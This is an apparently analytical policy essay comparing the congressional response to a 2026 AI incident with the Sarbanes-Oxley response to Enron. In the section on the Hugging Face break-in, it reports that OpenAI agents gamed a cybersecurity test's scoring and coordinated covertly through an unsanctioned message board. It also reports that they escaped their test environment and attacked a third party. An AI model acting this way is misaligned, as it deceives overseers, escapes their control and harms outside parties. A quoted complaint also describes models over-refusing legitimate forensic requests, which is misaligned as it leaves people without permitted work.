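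An incident might also convince people only when it is too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that one researcher, asked what would change their mind about the risk, said an AI would have to take control of a data center. The post also cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. An evaluation showing that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown was the evidence most likely to move the skeptics, but even that would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%.

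*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any disaster people could survive would almost certainly involve a system weaker than superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt. If a terrorist used a weaker system to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the terrorist was the real danger and that they needed to build stronger AI for defense.

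The best reply is that many AI incidents will have an obvious culprit. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that the public can blame an industry for a nuclear accident but not for a natural disease, and that large technology companies are already unpopular. Blame can have a political effect even when it is inaccurate. The culprit was clear when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether regulation would now follow. WorldCom's fraud was similarly clear because the company admitted it and disclosed the amount. An accident inside a named company is therefore a better candidate for a warning shot than a pandemic, although it may do too little harm to hold the public's attention.

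### Do legislatures act after such incidents?

Many laws have followed disasters, but these examples can mislead because people usually find them by starting with a famous law and looking for its cause. This is selection bias, because choosing cases this way favors one answer. Suppose a country has 100 disasters, 10 of which lead to a major law, and passes two more major laws without any disaster. Then 10 of the 12 laws, or 83%, followed a disaster, even though a disaster had only a 10% chance of leading to a law. The argument about AI depends on the second percentage, but lists of precedents usually suggest the first.

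A fairer test starts with the events and checks whether legislation followed. The table below does this for eight events. For each one, a law counts only if it is a major federal statute on the same problem and the president signed it within three years.

| Event | Major federal statute within three years | Time to signing |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 512 days |
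| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA Patriot Act | 45 days |
| Enron's announcement of its loss, October 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 287 days (35 after WorldCom's disclosure) |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 674 days |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | None | – |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | None | – |
| Equifax data breach, disclosed September 2017 | None | – |
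| Cambridge Analytica scandal, March 2018 | None | – |

The even split doesn't show how often laws follow disasters, because these events are not a random sample either. But they do show that a disaster's severity is a poor predictor of whether Congress will pass a law. Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers and spilled far more oil than the Exxon Valdez, but a House bill on drilling safety died in the Senate. At Sandy Hook, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults. Four months later, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

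The Equifax breach exposed personal data on about 147 million Americans, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Both were clear failures, but most victims never saw any direct consequence. Congress responded to Equifax mainly by making credit freezes free for consumers. Many plausible AI incidents, especially computer intrusions, look more like these cases than like the September 11 attacks.

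This fits the explanation in *On using crises to shift political will for AI* that strong laws follow harm people have felt. Its examples include thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on toxic waste. The essay argues that the public saw the Hugging Face break-in as a problem between two AI companies, and that an attack on a hospital or airport would have brought much stronger demands. But Sandy Hook was felt as deeply as any recent American event, so felt harm cannot be enough. Organized opposition to gun control remained strong after Sandy Hook, whereas the accountants had lost their political strength by 2002.

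Chatham House avoids some of the selection problem by choosing crises that ended differently. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and all the major economies were suffering at once. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to cyber crises, but little international governance resulted. COVID-19 did vastly more harm, yet governments still built no robust international system for similar threats, partly because they disputed the virus's origin and blamed one another. Three cases cannot establish how much each factor matters, but they support the idea that existing institutions and agreement about the cause make a legal response more likely.

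The forum debate over Three Mile Island shows how much predictions about AI regulation depend on the chosen precedent. Skeptics point out that COVID-19 killed millions without making governments take pandemics seriously. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* responds that Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, yet led to regulation that made new American reactors uneconomic. That overstates the accident's effect, because utilities had been canceling reactor orders for several years before it. Still, the accident is a useful example of a frightening event that did little measurable harm but helped a technology's already well-organized opponents.

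Legislatures sometimes act after incidents of this kind, as Congress did when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, but the precedents don't justify assuming that they always will.

### Would the law address the danger?

Romano complained that many provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had little to do with Enron, and a similar complaint could apply to AI regulation passed after an incident. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that the US responded to the attacks of 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. A crisis favors whoever has a proposal ready, as it did Levitt in 2002, whether or not the proposal fits the problem.

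One commentator replying to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* warns that Congress would write rules by its own criteria and might accidentally outlaw useful safety work. Other commentators worry that lawmakers would restrict the release of AI systems while leaving companies free to train more powerful ones in private. A reasonable answer is that companies unable to sell their models would earn less and attract less investment, so training would slow too. But the public would also learn less about what the newest systems could do.

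Barnett thinks badly designed rules are a greater danger than no rules. He cites the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong bipartisan support and made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who were not infringing copyright. Some critics say it discouraged computer security research. If he is right, AI safety advocates should spend more effort on the content of regulation and less on raising alarm.

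Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to counting on warning shots. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster and thinks the strategy would fail anyway. In her example, an AI system that manages intensive care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on, and those still interested disagree about what it means. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. ChatGPT was a warning to her because she already had firm views about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. She wants campaigners to give the public a general understanding of AI risk now, since nobody can predict the particular incident.

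Some of her readers replied that policy windows are real and that campaigners should prepare for them. Elmore doesn't really disagree, because she is arguing against the idea that a disaster could replace persuasion. But her claim about the public may be too strong. In 2002 few voters could have explained how an auditor's consulting contracts might corrupt an audit. They knew that companies had lied and that their savings had shrunk, and a few experts supplied the legislation. The public might need equally little education after an AI disaster with an obvious cause, but would need much more after one like her hospital example.

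Several organizations want governments to prepare their response before a major incident happens. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has called for an emergency playbook that adapts existing crisis procedures to AI, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before they are politically possible. It uses the Montreal Protocol as a model, because negotiators had an American-led amendment ready years before governments adopted a version of it in Kigali in 2016. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about the AI systems that companies use internally to be in place before the next major incident.

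Crisis exercises in Europe give some support to this advice. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly during the simulated crisis, and that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Reporting duties would help reduce that dependence even if no law followed the incident.

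*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that preparation is most valuable because the default response could be good or bad. But playbooks have a weakness that Romano would recognize. Anyone can write one, including AI companies, and a finished draft tends to get used whether or not it suits the event. A good playbook would therefore state which measures fit which kind of incident. For example, limits on training make sense if a model has escaped its developer's control, but would do little about a hospital that had installed a cheap and unreliable system.

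### A crash in AI share prices

Ribstein's bubble laws follow a financial crash, so his theory applies more directly to a collapse in the value of AI companies than to an AI accident. Some campaigners expect that such a collapse would also give the industry's critics a short period in which they could win restrictions, because funding would dry up, the press would turn hostile and executives would lose political influence. Their proposals include limits on computing power, stronger product liability and rules against taking data without permission. Artists, workers and environmentalists could all support some of these.

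This is close to Coffee's view that ordinary people can defeat a well-organized lobby only after a crash. But a crash would suggest to the public that companies had exaggerated what AI systems could do, whereas an accident would suggest that the systems are dangerously capable. Even campaigners who hope to use a crash accept that it would make rules against the risks of human-level or more capable AI harder to pass. Investors who had lost money would probably care more about how AI companies had reported their revenue and debts than about the safety of the models, and Congress could satisfy them through securities law alone.

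In 2002 falling share prices and corporate misconduct reinforced each other. The nearest AI equivalent would be a stock market crash that exposed a company's false statements to investors about the safety of its systems. Lawmakers could then address AI safety through disclosure rules that the SEC already enforces, and angry investors would support them.

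## How Washington responded to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, compared with 2002

Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had been taking a cybersecurity test, found a way to cheat within four hours, and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats.

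Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began to contain it before learning who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an account of the year's AI policy by the law firm Spencer Fane.

### Congress from July to December

House members had two bills ready within two days. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The bill would place more duties on larger companies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Larger developers would also have to publish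 a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow those systems down or shut them off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

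In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, asked for new language on containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside its test environment. He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Senators pushed several AI proposals in September, but neither chamber held a floor vote. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy of Louisiana had a kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence. None of the three proposals had a timetable, Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*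 (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders on 16 September, calling the incidents "warning shots" and asking Congress to act "before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Passage before the November elections already looked unlikely, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

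Democrats won control of Congress in those elections and take over in January 2027. By early December there were three main bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.
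- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

No federal statute on frontier AI had passed by 4 December.

### What the government did without a new law

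The White House had already shown it could stop a model without waiting for Congress. It suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June, more than a month before OpenAI's disclosure, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). An executive order also set up a review of frontier models before release. The review was officially voluntary, and five Democratic senators complained in August that the standards were opaque and the oversight unpredictable, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues described the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

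Other authorities used existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

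The closest parallel in 2002 is the SEC's proposal for its own auditor oversight board, which came five days before WorldCom's admission. Congress passed a law anyway. A statute sets out the standard companies have to meet, and it lasts longer than an executive requirement, as President Trump's revocation of President Biden's AI order shows. Schiff and his colleagues gave an example of the harm that vague oversight can do. They wrote that the company in the July break-in had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models refused too many requests. They worried that American labs were overcorrecting to satisfy a review process that outsiders couldn't see.

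### The comparison in days

By 5 December 2026, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. On 2 March 2002, 137 days after Enron's announcement, Oxley's mild bill had been introduced two weeks earlier, the Senate Banking Committee was still holding hearings, and neither chamber had voted.

| Milestone | Days after Enron's announcement (16 October 2001) | Days after OpenAI's disclosure (21 July 2026) |
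|---|---|---|
| Main House bill goes to committee | 121 | 2 |
| First passage by either chamber | 190 | None by day 137 |
| President signs | 287 | None by day 137 |
| Congressional elections | 385 | 105 |
| That Congress ends | 444 | 166 |

It's too early to say that Congress has been slower than it was after Enron. If Congress kept to the 2002 schedule, one chamber would pass a bill in late January 2027 and the president would sign it in early May.

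The comparison depends heavily on the starting point, though. Sarbanes-Oxley became law only 35 days after WorldCom's admission, and by that standard Congress was already late in August 2026. Enron is the fairer starting point, because Enron and the Hugging Face break-in were each the first incident in their field to alarm Congress on this scale. But the slow part of 2002 was drafting a bill and getting it through a divided committee, whereas in 2026 a bipartisan bill existed almost at once and its sponsors still could not get a vote.

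Congress also had less time to pass a bill. Enron collapsed with well over a year left in the congressional term, while OpenAI made its disclosure with less than six months left. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them and committees will have to start over.

### Which of the 2002 conditions held

There were more ready proposals in 2026 than in 2002, and more people to promote them. Trahan and Obernolte had negotiated for months before the break-in. Trahan fits the description of a policy entrepreneur about as well as Levitt did and, unlike him, has a vote in Congress.

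As in 2002, there was more than one scandal. Within a few weeks of each other, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. That made it hard to blame one careless company, just as Adelphia and Tyco had made it hard to blame only Enron. But none of these disclosures affected Congress as WorldCom's had, probably because they did less damage to the public's money. In 2002 share prices were falling and workers had lost their pensions, while in 2026 the direct victim was a technology company that most voters had never used.

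The AI industry still has access to lawmakers and can influence the details of a law it says it wants. Accountants, discredited and nearly silent in 2002, could no longer do this by July of that year. The largest AI companies were asking for regulation, which Schiff welcomed in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

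Congress had less to build on in 2026 than in 2002. The SEC already had decades of legal authority over public companies when lawmakers placed the PCAOB under it. The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, but no regulator comparable to the SEC, so each of the three December bills would have to create one.

Midterm elections were approaching in both years, and in 2002 they pushed the parties to outdo each other on reform. In 2026, Congress did not vote on a frontier AI law before the elections. The elections did bring the change of officeholders that was missing in 2002, but a Democratic Congress will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto, and only one of the three bills has a Republican sponsor.

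Republicans wanted a federal AI law to preempt, or override, state laws, an obstacle that hardly figured in the votes of 2002. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. A clause in the July FRONTIER Act, aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, would have blocked new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. In a September letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go further. The December bills do both. The FRONTIER Act may well have lost its Republican co-author because it dropped preemption, although neither he nor Trahan has ruled out an agreement.

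### Old proposals and a new incident

Romano complained that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's promoters took old proposals that had little to do with the scandal and attached them to it. Much of what Congress considered in 2026 was also old. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed mandatory government testing in 2025, with a ban on deployment for companies that refused and fines of at least $1 million a day, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. The licensed verifiers and published safety frameworks come from the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* describes both. Trahan had joined that effort because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

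The FRONTIER Act was barely a response to the break-in. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, so nearly all of it must predate the news. Yet its definition of catastrophic risk already covered cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. That definition closely describes what had just happened, which shows that an old proposal can fit a new incident when it rests on a correct guess about what will go wrong.

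Fitting the incident is easier than preventing it, and here the record is poor:

- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had no disclosure duties before training or internal use, a gap that MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticized. One of the two OpenAI models in the break-in was an unreleased prototype, so the government might never have heard of it.
- The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control, and a verifier with access to its records might have found weaknesses in the test environment. But emergency orders require a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would have been hard to show that in July.
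- The AI Kill Switch Act, the most direct response by its title, generally leaves out incidents during structured testing. The break-in might therefore not have qualified for a shutdown order, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out. Companies would also have had 15 days to report an incident, and this one lasted about a week.

Subramanyam's containment language was much closer to the actual failure, because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that should have held them. In July, Public Citizen also complained in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) that companies could run such tests without enforceable containment standards.

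The SAFE AI Act is the best match among the later bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and Hugging Face was such a third party. Its sponsors also refer to the incident openly. "Their own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems," Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. One provision is also a clear example of what Romano described. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, which in practice could stop a company from fully automating its AI research. That may be wise, and Hashim considers it the most important part of the bill, but it addresses a fear about future AI systems rather than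 the failure at OpenAI.

The delay seems to have helped in one respect, since the December bills fit the incident better than the July bills and are also stronger. Romano would expect the better fit, because she thinks lawmakers in a hurry know too little. The greater strength is hard to reconcile with Coffee's view that lobbyists weaken reform as attention fades. But his theory is mostly about what happens to laws after they pass, and it's much easier to write a strong bill than to pass one.

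### Licensed verifiers and the PCAOB

Writers who take the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model for AI mostly want its auditing system, and the July FRONTIER Act comes close to copying that system. A developer would write a safety framework, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied with it. Section 404 treats financial controls in much the same way. The new under secretary would license and oversee the verification organizations, a role similar to the PCAOB's.

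The verifiers would have a harder job than accountants. A financial auditor checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules, while a verifier under the July bill would decide whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, supporters of the June draft called this a "crash test" of the product rather than an audit of whether a lab had kept its word. Car safety regulators know what a crash is and can repeat it in a laboratory, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe, so two competent verifiers could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

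Verifiers would also depend heavily on their clients. Only about five companies fall into the top tier that must retain a verifier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covered more than 16,000. A verifier that lost one client would lose about a fifth of its possible market. Andersen had thousands of clients and still failed to stand up to Enron. Romano's evidence that consulting rarely corrupted audits comes from that much larger market, so it is weak evidence that verifiers would stay independent.

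Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with this problem through independent audit committees and the consulting ban. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no such rules. According to the summary, the FRONTIER Act leaves licensing and oversight to later regulation and calls for an annual GAO report on whether the verifiers are still independent of the industry. It does give verifiers one strong power, a referral to the Secretary of Commerce, which they must make within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary also lists no equivalent of Sarbanes-Oxley's signed certifications, although the preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* identifies personal liability as one of the things missing.

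Steele argues that industry bodies can play only a narrow role in regulation. That argument applies most strongly to the revised FRONTIER Act, because without binding federal standards a verifier would have to rely more on the industry's own idea of good practice. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September objected to company-written rules for the same reason. Congress faced a similar problem in 2002, when it moved the power to set auditing standards for public companies from the accounting profession to the PCAOB. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government employees do the testing. That would remove the conflict of interest over fees, but the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

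Some of these questions may be settled before Congress acts, because the White House requires frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. No statute yet gives anyone the power to license those auditors, inspect their work or stop them from selling other services to the same clients.
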